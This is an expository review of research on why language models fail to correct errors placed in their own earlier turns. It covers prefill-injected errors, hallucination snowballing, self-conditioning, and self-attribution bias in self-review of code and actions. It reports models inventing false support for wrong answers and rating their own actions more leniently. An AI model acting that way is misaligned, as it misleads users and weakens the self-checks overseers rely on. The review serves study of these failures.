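# Why language models defend errors in text presented as their own earlier output

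## How a model meets its own earlier text, and what counts as defending an error

Large language models sometimes leave a mistake uncorrected in their own earlier output but correct the same mistake when it comes from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a minimal example. A user asks for the answer to 1 + 1. The reply in the model's turn reads "The answer is 3", and the model ends its turn there. When Tsui moves the wrong answer into the user's message, the model corrects it to 2 and suggests using a calculator or counting blocks if the user is still unsure.

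So the model can do the arithmetic. Researchers disagree about why it doesn't use that ability in the first case, and about how often anything like this happens outside a laboratory. The answers have some practical importance because developers increasingly ask models to check their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding agents that review their own code before it goes into a project, and assistants that judge whether their own next action is safe.

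In this example, Tsui wrote the sentence containing the 3 into the model's turn and let the model continue from there. The model generated only the marker that ends the turn. Whether this is a fair test of how a model treats its own mistakes depends on what "its own" can mean for a language model.

### A conversation is one run of text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of such steps:

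P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", and everything to its right is the context, which includes the question and the model's answer so far. In ordinary generation, a model can't delete what it has written, so once "3" is in the context, it stays there and affects every later token. The model can only correct it by writing more, such as "wait, that is wrong".

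A chat is still a single sequence of tokens for the model to continue. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, explains how a template turns a list of messages into that sequence. The template marks each piece with a role label, usually system (standing instructions), user, assistant (the model itself) or tool (the output of a calculator or a search, for example). Developers choose their own markers, so even two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, use different ones. Mistral's template brackets the user's messages, while Zephyr's puts a label before each speaker's messages. The markers strongly affect the output. Hugging Face warns that if the software leaves off the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

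A model's "own earlier text" is a stretch of context under the assistant label. The model keeps no separate record of having written it, so if two contexts match token for token, the model computes the same probabilities for what comes next, whoever wrote them. Authorship could still leave a trace in the text, because a model tends to produce phrasing to which it assigns high probability, and another writer may not.

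### Planted errors, and errors of the model's own

Prefill is text that someone else places in the assistant's turn, so that the model continues from it or answers after it as if the model had written it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used to recommend prefill to customers for routine purposes such as skipping a preamble or forcing a particular output format. Researchers use it to insert mistakes, called injected errors, as Tsui did with the 3.

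In a same-turn test, the model continues an unfinished reply that already contains the planted error. In a previous-turn test, that reply is complete, and the model responds to a new user message in a new turn. Khullar and colleagues use both arrangements and compare them with a baseline in which the same material appears in a user's message in a new conversation.

Same-turn prefill is getting harder on commercial models. According to Anthropic's *プロンプティングのベストプラクティス*, the Japanese edition of its current prompting guide, Claude models starting with the 4.6 generation return an error if a request ends with a half-written assistant message, though they still accept assistant messages earlier in the conversation. An outside researcher testing a current Claude model therefore has to put the error in a finished turn and ask about it afterwards, which isn't quite the situation in the 1 + 1 example.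 Tsui worked mostly with open models for this reason.

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of working, usually with checks and reversals, before they answer. This working often goes in a separate field. Hugging Face's guide explains that prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before the model has written anything, so the model cannot go back and think inside it, whereas prefilling the reasoning field leaves the block open. The experimenter's choice of field can therefore determine whether a reasoning model has its main means of checking available when it encounters a planted error.

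When a model gets a sum wrong and fails to fix it, it may be unable to do the sum, or it may be able to but still fail to correct its own text. To separate these causes, Tsui plants the same error once under the assistant label and once in the user's message. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, inability cannot explain why it left the other uncorrected. Planted errors are less realistic, though, because a model might never have written "1 + 1 = 3" unaided, and the planted sentence may differ from the model's own writing in ways that a real mistake would not.

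Researchers usually call text on-policy if the model under test generated it, and off-policy if it came from another model, a person or an experimenter. Peer text is text that a model reads while working and that another model, or another running copy of the same model, wrote. It fits this division badly. A copy's output comes from the same weights and has the same style, but the model reading it did not produce it in the current conversation, and it usually arrives under a user or tool label.

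Khullar and colleagues also distinguish stated from implied authorship. Authorship is stated when the model is told who wrote the text ("you wrote this"), and implied when only the text's position in the conversation indicates who wrote it. An experimenter can make the two conflict, for instance by putting a model's own work in a user message and telling the model that it is the author.

### Four behaviours that go under one name

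"Defending an error" describes what the output looks like, without implying pride or motive. The term covers at least four different things.

A model builds on an error when it uses the error as a premise. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) plant wrong steps in the working of AI agents (models that pursue a task over many steps), such as 5 × 16 = 96 (the correct value is 80). If the model then added 4 and got 100, it would be building on the error without arguing for it.

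A model that justifies an error has to make new false claims. For example, after wrongly calling a prime number composite, it may then list factors for it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where the model rejects those same supporting claims when asked about them separately.

A model can also fail to name the error. Chen and colleagues distinguish explicit correction, where the model identifies the wrong claim and rejects it, from silent re-derivation, where it works the problem out again and reaches the right answer without mentioning that an earlier line was false. Silent re-derivation is good enough for someone who only wants the total, but much less useful for a second program that has already read the false line and acted on it.

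A model can rate an error too favourably without continuing the faulty text. Khullar and colleagues ask a model to score a piece of code or an action for correctness or risk, usually from 0 to 10, or to say whether the code should be accepted. They define self-attribution bias as a more favourable verdict when the conversation implies that the model produced what it is rating.

These measures can give different results for the same response. Suppose the planted line is 5 × 16 = 96, and the model uses the correct value, 80, to finish the problem correctly without mentioning the 96. Tsui's score measures whether the final answer is right, so the response would count as a success. Chen and colleagues check whether the model named and rejected the false claim, so they would count it as a failure. Khullar and colleagues would have nothing to record, because nobody asked for a rating. In *Self-Preference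 Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) test whether a model accepts a correction to its own draft when a checking program has already confirmed that the correction works. They read the earlier literature as covering separate tasks, some of which show bias and some of which don't.

The studies also calculate the shortfall differently. Tsui reports it as a proportion of the model's correction rate for user errors, while Chen and colleagues report a difference in percentage points. If a model corrects 80% of errors from users and 20% of errors in its own turn, the shortfall is 75% by Tsui's formula and 60 percentage points by subtraction. Figures from different studies therefore cannot be compared as if they measured the same quantity, and a large effect in one study does not contradict a small effect in another.

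### What the early research could not separate

Researchers first studied self-correction to find out whether a model could improve an answer by reviewing it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, meaning review without outside feedback. They prompted a model to answer a question, criticise its answer, and then answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 74.7% on the same problems, but from 75.8% to 41.8% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Some earlier papers had reported gains from similar procedures, which Huang and colleagues traced to using the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing.

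GPT-3.5 did badly on the common-sense test largely because it gave up right answers for wrong ones, which is hardly stubbornness. The models judged their own answers poorly, and that can lead a model to retract a right answer as easily as to defend a wrong one.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2, marked the first logical mistake in each, and asked five models to locate it. GPT-4 did best, at 52.87% accuracy overall, on tasks as simple as sorting words alphabetically. To test correction, they used the known location of the mistake to discard the faulty step, had PaLM 2 generate a different one, and let it finish the solution from there. On a task that requires tracking shuffled objects, this corrected about 44%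 of the wrong answers, compared with about 20% when they went back to a random step.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a later survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, reached a similar view of the field. It found no convincing case of a model correcting itself in general tasks using feedback it had produced from prompting alone, apart from some tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or had been fine-tuned (trained further) on large sets of examples. Kamoi and colleagues identified producing good feedback as the bottleneck, since models could generally use it once they had it.

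None of this work could distinguish errors a model cannot find from errors it can find but misses in its own text. Doing so requires showing the model the same error in the same context and changing only its apparent source. In the self-review tests of Huang and colleagues, models saw only their own answers, so the results don't show whether they would have caught the errors they missed in someone else's work. Tyen and colleagues came closer, because four of their five models read another model's solutions. Those models' low scores suggest that finding mistakes was hard for the models of 2023 regardless of who had made them. But no model saw the same solution presented once as its own and once as someone else's, and Tyen and colleagues leave that comparison for further work in a footnote. In their correction experiments, PaLM 2 never had to reject a step of its own, because the procedure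 had already removed the bad step. Kamoi and colleagues deliberately excluded cases where one model corrects another, because they were asking whether a model can improve its own response.

If a model corrects an error in the user's text but not the matching error in text presented as its own, the matched pair shows that it had the knowledge to correct both. The pair doesn't show whether the model had that knowledge if it misses both errors.

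### The rival explanations

Zhang and colleagues hold that a model learns to continue text coherently, so a false statement already in the context makes statements that agree with it more likely. Tsui argues that models can correct themselves, but that post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, included few examples of this. Chen and colleagues think the role label determines whether a model treats a claim as a separate object it can reject, which it does when the claim appears under another label but not when it appears in the model's own working. Khullar and colleagues find that models judge actions more leniently when the conversation implies that the model took them itself. Sceptics think the effect is weak, or confined to certain tasks, and that training models to reason removes much of it.

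These accounts can overlap, since a gap in the training data might be what gives the role label its effect. They lead to different predictions about peer text, such as an error from another copy of the model that arrives in a tool message. If the role label alone causes the leniency, the model should be no more lenient toward that error than toward a stranger's. If the leniency depends on the model recognising its own kind of writing, some of it should remain when the label changes.

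## The view that a model stays consistent with whatever is already written

Writing that states an answer usually goes on to support it. After "No, 9677 is not a prime number", a reader expects a pair of factors. A model trained to predict text learns this pattern, so once "No" is in the context, the model is likely to give factors even if the number is prime.

As an inequality, the claim is:

P(false reason | question, wrong answer) > P(false reason | question)

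On this view, a model predicts each next word from the text so far, and that text doesn't identify who wrote the wrong answer. An error typed in by an experimenter should therefore have the same effect as one the model generated. This explains why a model would argue for an error without assuming that it favours its own work or that its developers left something out of post-training.

Zhang and colleagues point to a mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias, that should make this worse. During training, a model predicts the next word of finished text written by people, but in use it predicts the next word after its own output, including any mistakes. Finished text also rarely shows the writer's revisions, so the training data contains few examples of someone noticing a mistake halfway through an answer and correcting it.

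### Questions that a model answers too soon

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues needed questions that a chat model would answer before working anything out, and whose wrong answers would call for false claims that are easy to check. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- Primality testing asks whether a number is prime. The numbers are random primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer is always yes.
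- Senator search asks whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college. Zhang and colleagues removed the pairs for which such a senator existed, so the answer is always no.
- Graph connectivity lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asks whether some series of flights leads from one city to another. The answer is again always no.

A model that gets one of these questions wrong and then explains its answer has to invent a false detail, such as a factor of a prime, a degree the senator never took, or a flight that isn't on the list.

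The chat models of the time nearly always put the answer first. GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 98.40% of the time. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers first has only one pass in which to solve the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a single pass can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a highly parallel circuit of fixed depth can handle. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, graph connectivity and primality testing fall outside this class. The result holds only above a certain problem size, so it doesn't prove that a model must fail on twelve flights, but it makes it unsurprising that the first word is often a guess. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more passes, but when the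 answer comes first, those passes come too late to inform it.

When a model answered wrongly, Zhang and colleagues took the claim supporting the answer and asked the same model about it in a new session, without the earlier answer in the context. For a false factorisation, they asked about each factor separately ("Is 10733 divisible by 3?"). For a claim about a senator, they asked whether that person had represented the state and attended the college. For a claim about a flight, they supplied the list of flights again and asked whether the flight was valid. They counted a false claim as a snowballed hallucination only if the model rejected it in the new session.

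In the example that opens the paper, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, but 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April and May 2023, and also on LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. For each model, the last column gives the share of its own false claims that it rejected in the new session, averaged over the three sets.

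| Model | Wrong on primes | Wrong on senators | Wrong on flights | Average error rate | Own false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 30.6% | 82.0% | 60.1% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 83.4% | 87% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 49.6% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 66.7% | 94% |

Most of these error rates are worse than chance. Because every question in a set has the same correct answer, they partly reflect a tendency to say yes or no and are a poor measure of how well the models could do arithmetic. The rejection rates matter more for the argument, but they vary widely around the averages. GPT-3.5 rejected 96.6% of its invented flights but only 36.9% of its invented factorisations, so for most of its wrong answers about primes there is no evidence that it could recognise the error. The follow-up questions about factors were also biased. The numbers were all prime, so the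 correct answer was always no, and a model inclined to say no would have appeared better at recognising its errors than it was.

In a March 2024 rerun, GPT-3.5 had an average error rate of 88.6% and GPT-4 had one of 75.9%, and both models rejected more than 90% of their own false claims. All of these models are several generations old. The figures come from chat systems that answered immediately, which reasoning models are trained not to do.

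### What sampling and prompting changed

Zhang and colleagues ran the main tests at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Raising the temperature makes less likely tokens more probable, so a model that only slightly preferred "No" would sometimes say "Yes". At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-4's average error rate fell only slightly, from 83.4% to 81.7%, and it still rejected 85% of its false claims.

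Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once and picks the one with the highest overall probability. In principle, a text that began with the right answer could overtake one that began with the wrong answer and had to justify it. Zhang and colleagues could only try this on LLaMA2-70B-chat, with ten candidates. Errors fell from 49.6% to 35.2% on primes and rose from 53.0% to 73.0% on senators, and the average stayed at 66.7%. This is roughly what the consistency view predicts, because if a wrong answer with matching false reasons is a very probable text, searching harder for probable texts won't get rid of it.

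Asking the models to think step by step helped far more, at least with the two OpenAI models. GPT-4's average error rate dropped from 83.4% to 3.9%, and GPT-3.5's from 60.1% to 9.4%. LLaMA2-70B-chat didn't improve. When GPT-4 still made errors, they were usually of the same kind as before, and it rejected 55 of its 58 false claims when asked about them separately. Zhang and colleagues then combined three problems into one question, such as whether any of three numbers was not prime. With the same step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 got 56.9% of these wrong and GPT-3.5 got 60.2%. They read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to answers early.

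A model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, even when the reasoning comes first in the text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer". The model may then justify an answer that is not yet in the text, which consistency with the written text can't explain.

### Whether the model knew better

A model that rejects a claim in a separate session may not have made the claim for the sake of consistency. Zhang and colleagues removed the wrong answer from the follow-up session, but they also asked an easier question, since checking whether 13 divides 9677 takes less work than finding a factor. The easier question may account for some of the difference between the sessions.

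Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) ran a tighter test in *From Architecture to Output*, keeping the question fixed and changing only the claim the model had committed to. They collected 111 answers in which one of three newer models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. The researchers cut each answer off at the wrong fact, replaced that fact with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, so what a model writes next does depend heavily on what is already there. The models had not corrected themselves in any of the 111 original answers.

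Sadi and colleagues then ran two controls that Zhang's design lacked. They swapped in a different wrong fact, which reduced later errors about as much as swapping in the correct one. They also asked each question again with no earlier answer in the context, and the models got 2 of the 111 right. On these questions, then, the models elaborated on whatever answer was in the context because they could rarely produce the correct one, not because commitment to the earlier answer overrode it. Sadi and colleagues accept that such commitment may still override correct answers on Zhang's questions, which concern things the models could check.

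The consistency view predicts that a model will produce false support for any wrong fact, whoever supplied it, so the result for the substituted wrong fact appears to count against it. But the comparison is uneven, because the original answers were selected for having gone on to make further claims and the new continuations were not. Some of the improvement would probably have appeared whatever Sadi and colleagues had substituted.

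In longer conversations, models don't always stick to their errors. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of invented facts and citations over several turns, found 299 incorrect references in GPT-5's first replies. The model repeated only 16 of them (5.35%) in later turns, although later questions may not have called for the same references. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) describes models that waver when a dialogue starts from a made-up answer. In one case a model named the wrong musical, briefly mentioned the right one, noted that this contradicted its previous answer, and went back to the wrong one. The consistency view explains the return to the error but not the wavering. The paper also treats repeated reversals as a sign that the first answer was a hallucination, which wouldn't work if models reliably kept to their earlier answers.

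### Errors that make new errors likelier

Snowballing concerns false claims that support an earlier one. A history of mistakes can also make a model worse at steps that have nothing to defend. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that is trivial at each step. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its value, adds it to a running total and reports the new total:

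Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D[kₜ]

Here kₜ is the word named in turn t, D[kₜ] is its value, and the total starts at zero. The model needs no outside knowledge or plan. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Some of that is expected. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, that is about 37% for 100 steps. But Sinha and colleagues found that p itself fell as the task went on. They counted an update as correct if it followed from the model's previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline reflects new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. For example, if the true total is 57, the model has reported 60, and the next value is −32, then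 28 counts as correct even though the true total is now 25.

A model's accuracy might fall during a conversation because the conversation gets long or because the model's earlier answers contain errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. When every earlier answer was right, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

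Length alone reduced accuracy much less in larger models. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were close to perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this decline comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its context. The model continues the pattern the examples set, and larger models are better at this. When the history is full of wrong sums, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum.

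*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports a similar pattern in long factual answers with no planted errors. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 1.71 times as likely. The ratio rises partly because the larger model makes far fewer errors after a supported claim (29%, compared with 74%). These rates imply that the chance of one unsupported claim following another fell from about 80% to about 50%. The larger model was therefore more reliable in both situations, although its error rate increased more in relative terms after an unsupported claim. Some topics are also harder than others, which makes errors cluster even if none of them causes the next. Chakrabarti tried to control for this by looking only at answers that mixed supported and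 unsupported claims, and the effect remained.

Turning on thinking mode in the Qwen3 models removed self-conditioning in Sinha's task. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the right result, may weaken its tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The models also wrote new working each turn without referring back to their earlier answers, so the wrong totals may have influenced them less. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning, and telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results. Deleting older turns from the context did help, which suggests that either the content or the length of those turns was causing errors.

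It is uncertain how far this carries over to real work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of those on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They looked for agents that repeated the same mistake, but an agent may also do that because it can't find a better option.

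A planted number can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a long list of records and number each one. After the hundredth record, he added 10 to the number in the model's latest answer. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false value. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count, usually after one step. The model accepted the correction as readily as the error, which fits the consistency view well and doesn't look like stubbornness. But the model would have had to recount more than a hundred records to notice the error unaided, and adding one to the last number is much easier.

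### The same error from the assistant and from the user

If only the written text matters, a wrong answer should mislead a model whether the user or the assistant appears to have given it. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in *Pigeonholing*. In one condition, the user asks a question and mentions a wrong answer they think is correct. In the other, one or more earlier assistant turns give the wrong answer, and the user asks the question again without comment. The wrong answer is a randomly chosen incorrect option for multiple-choice questions, and usually the model's own most common mistake for maths and coding.

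On six sets of multiple-choice questions, three small open models had these average accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | No planted error | One assistant error | Five assistant errors | One user error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 49.3 | 50.0 |

One error in an earlier assistant turn lowered accuracy in all three models, and repeating it lowered accuracy further. But a single error from the user lowered each model's overall accuracy more than a single error from the assistant did, although the reverse was true on some question sets.

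Nam and colleagues also tested three commercial models on 43 problems about shapes in space. GPT-4.1 fell from 45.6% to 16.6% after two wrong assistant turns and to 17.9% after one wrong suggestion from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.9% to 38.1% and 41.3% in the same conditions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 84.6% to 79.3% and 68.6%. Nam and colleagues report that the models lost an average of 37% of their original score after assistant errors and 39% after user errors. In percentage points, the average losses were 20 and 22. The unequal number of errors also makes the two conditions harder to compare.

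Nam and colleagues took 56 controversial claims, found which side each model usually favoured, and planted the opposite view. The models switched sides in 28% of their responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, in 18% when the user held it, and in fewer than 5% when no view was planted. So a view presented as the model's own had more influence than the user's on matters of opinion, although the user's suggestion usually had at least as much influence on questions with a right answer.

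These comparisons vary more than the role label. The user's suggestion is in the same message as the question, while the assistant's error comes in an earlier message. After that error, the user repeats the question, which might itself suggest that something was wrong with the first reply. Models are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that has its own causes.

The study does establish that models strongly copy earlier answers, even ones they would have been unlikely to give. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Nam and colleagues measured how widely a model's choices were spread over the four options in 50 attempts, on a scale from 0 to 2 bits. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.58 with no planted answers. Planting two earlier assistant turns lowered the score to 0.09 when they gave a wrong answer and to 0.07 when they gave the right one. Right answers therefore had about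 the same effect as wrong ones, which would not happen if the model were defending its mistakes in particular.

Thinking doesn't always remove the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed up to 2,048 tokens of thinking and still lost more than a third of its accuracy on the spatial problems. That limit may have been too low, or thinking may help with running totals but not when the earlier turns contain a complete answer to the question the model is facing. Nam and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. Training on conversations with planted mistakes raised accuracy after assistant errors by 43% relative to the same training without the mistakes, but the trained models didn't reliably get better at fixing mistakes they had made themselves.

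### Where the view falls short

Sadi and colleagues compared two families of small models, Pythia and Mamba, that share their training data but combine information from the context by different mechanisms. They put a false statement among true ones, for example that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and asked about it. At 1.4 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 648 of 666 questions and Mamba on 186. The prompts told the models to answer from the text, so repeating it was partly a matter of following instructions. Even so, the training objective alone can't explain such a large difference between models trained on the same data.

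The more serious difficulty for this view is that moving a sentence, without changing it, can affect whether a model corrects it. The model Tsui tested corrected "The answer is 3" in the user's turn but not in its own, and across all his tests the shortfall in correcting errors in the model's own turn averaged 64.5%. If a statement simply made agreeing statements more likely, it should do so in either turn.

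The view can reasonably be extended to role labels, since they are part of the text too, but it then loses most of its appeal. In the conversations a chat model learns from, assistants often correct users, and speakers seldom contradict themselves in the middle of a reply. A model that continues each speaker in the usual way would therefore treat an error in the user's turn differently from one in its own. But assistants also often agree with users, so the extended view fits Tsui's result and Nam's equally well, and would have fitted the opposite results too. To predict a particular case, one has to know what the training data taught the model to do after each label, and the training and the label then explain the behavior.

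If the original view is right, a model should go along with an error written by another model, or by a copy of itself, as readily as with the same error in its own turn.

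## The view that models can correct themselves but were not trained to

The consistency view can't easily explain why a model would correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error uncorrected in its own turn. Tsui built Self-Correction Bench to measure that difference and attributes it to gaps in post-training rather than a lack of ability.

His evidence that models can correct themselves is strong, at least for planted errors. His explanation of why they don't is plausible but less well supported, partly because adding corrections to the training data doesn't always teach a model to fix the mistakes it actually makes.

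### The matched test

Each item in the benchmark is a question with a faulty answer or working. Tsui places this faulty text in the model's turn in one version and in the user's message in the other. He doesn't ask the model to check the work in either version, because he wants the two prompts to differ as little as possible. The model succeeds if its final answer is correct, which Gemini 2.5 Flash judges against the known solution. Tsui also gave 238 responses to two other judge models, and all three agreed on 95% of them.

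The items come from three datasets:

- SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school maths problems. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each correct solution, which could be a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or a slip in the calculation. Gemini then checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer.
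- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder maths problems, with mistakes that a language model made while trying to solve them.

One PRM800K-SC problem asks how many ways a committee of five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a table if each party sits together. The faulty solution counts 5!/2 = 60 orders for the Democrats and 60 for the Republicans, and gets 7,200. But five people in a block can sit in 5! = 120 orders, so the answer is 2 × 120 × 120 = 28,800. A model made this mistake without being prompted to, so it is more realistic than "1 + 1 = 3", but most of the models Tsui tested did not write it themselves.

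Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 65.5% of the GSM8K-SC items correctly when the error was in its own turn and 97.4% when it was in the user's. The ratio of the two is 0.672, so the blind spot is 0.328, or about 33%. If a model never answers correctly when the error is in the user's turn, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero, because there is no evidence that the model could have corrected its own errors.

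Because the blind spot is a ratio, a model that corrects fewer errors in both its own turn and the user's can still have a smaller blind spot. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on 24.6% of items when the error was in its own turn and 35.9% when it was in the user's, a blind spot of about 31%. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 47.5% and 77.5%, a blind spot of about 39%.

### How large the shortfall was

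Tsui tested 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, including four Qwen3 models with their thinking mode turned off. Their blind spots averaged 64.5%. The first two rows below give the average accuracies behind that figure. The other rows show what happened when Tsui added a single word after the error in the model's turn.

| Condition | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
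| Error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Model's turn, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's turn, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

The models solved most of the grade-school problems when the planted mistake appeared to be the user's, so inability can't explain the drop from 88.1% to 18.3% when it appeared to be their own.

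Models differed widely from these averages. When the error was in the model's own turn, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial answers, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B each corrected 0.4%. On GSM8K-SC, correction rates ranged from 58.0% for Qwen2.5-72B to 1.1% for Mistral-Small-24B. Tsui found moderate correlations between models' scores on the three datasets and interprets these as evidence of a general limitation. But Llama 4 Scout corrected only 24.0% of the errors in GSM8K-SC, so a model can do well on the easy questions and much worse on longer ones.

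Two commercial models that allowed the necessary prefill showed the same pattern. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's turn but only 42.7% of those in its own, where Haiku corrected 69.2%. On the harder datasets, Sonnet 4's blind spot was much smaller than Haiku's. Both models are well behind current ones, so these figures show that the effect occurred in commercial systems, but not how large it is today.

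Tsui also tested models outside mathematics, using logic puzzles and shuffled-object problems from the collection that Tyen and colleagues had made from PaLM 2's solutions. This covered much of the comparison they had left for further work. Four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8%. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, solved 93.1% of the shuffled-object problems when the faulty working came from the user, but 12.7% when it was in the model's own turn.

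The settings Tsui chose don't seem to explain the results. Raising the temperature from his usual zero to 0.6 changed little. Raising his usual response limit of 1,024 tokens to 4,096 on PRM800K-SC helped mainly with errors in the user's turn, where DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 93.8%. Its accuracy on errors in its own turn rose only from 47.5% to 50.9%.

### Silence and turn position

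Moving the error from the user's message to the model's turn changes the role label and also lets the model stop without writing anything more. The model has to start a new turn and write something in response to a user's message, but it can end its own turn immediately after an error such as "The answer is 3.", since that already looks like a complete reply and the user hasn't asked for another.

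Tsui found that empty responses were common in Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, which all scored very low on errors in their own turns. He counts an empty response as a failure to correct. That is reasonable for a user who needs the right answer, but it makes the blind spot a poor measure of how often a model argues for an error, because a model that writes nothing after "The answer is 3." has neither justified the 3 nor built on it.

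In the main results for the two longer datasets, the planted working breaks off before the final answer, so the model has to continue. Silence is therefore less of a problem there, but the blind spots were still large. Tsui also found that, on average, the blind spot was much larger when the planted text included a final answer. This could be because committing to an answer makes the model less likely to change it, as Zhang and colleagues would predict, or because the reply already looks finished.

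Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of the role label from that of the turn's position. He therefore describes his results as an effect of "conversational role" and makes no claim about whether a model recognises text as its own. Chen and colleagues address the problem of separating label from position in their experiments with relabelled text.

### What happened with the models' own mistakes

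Tsui also tested models on mistakes they had made themselves, taken from two existing collections, ProcessBench and RewardBench 2. He put each mistake in a user's message to the model that had made it. The models had left all these mistakes uncorrected in their own turns, so their score for correcting them there was zero by construction. The blind spot formula would therefore give a meaningless 100% for any model that caught even one mistake in the user's message, so Tsui reports how many they caught instead.

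The models recovered from few of their mistakes. In ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions, Qwen2-7B recovered from 6.1% of its mistakes, Qwen2.5-7B from 6.4% and Llama-3.1-8B from 9.9%. Leaving out the two hardest sources of problems raised these figures to between 10.5% and 12.5%. In RewardBench 2, the rates were between 4.3% and 10.8%. Some samples were small, with only 76 factual mistakes for Qwen2.5-7B.

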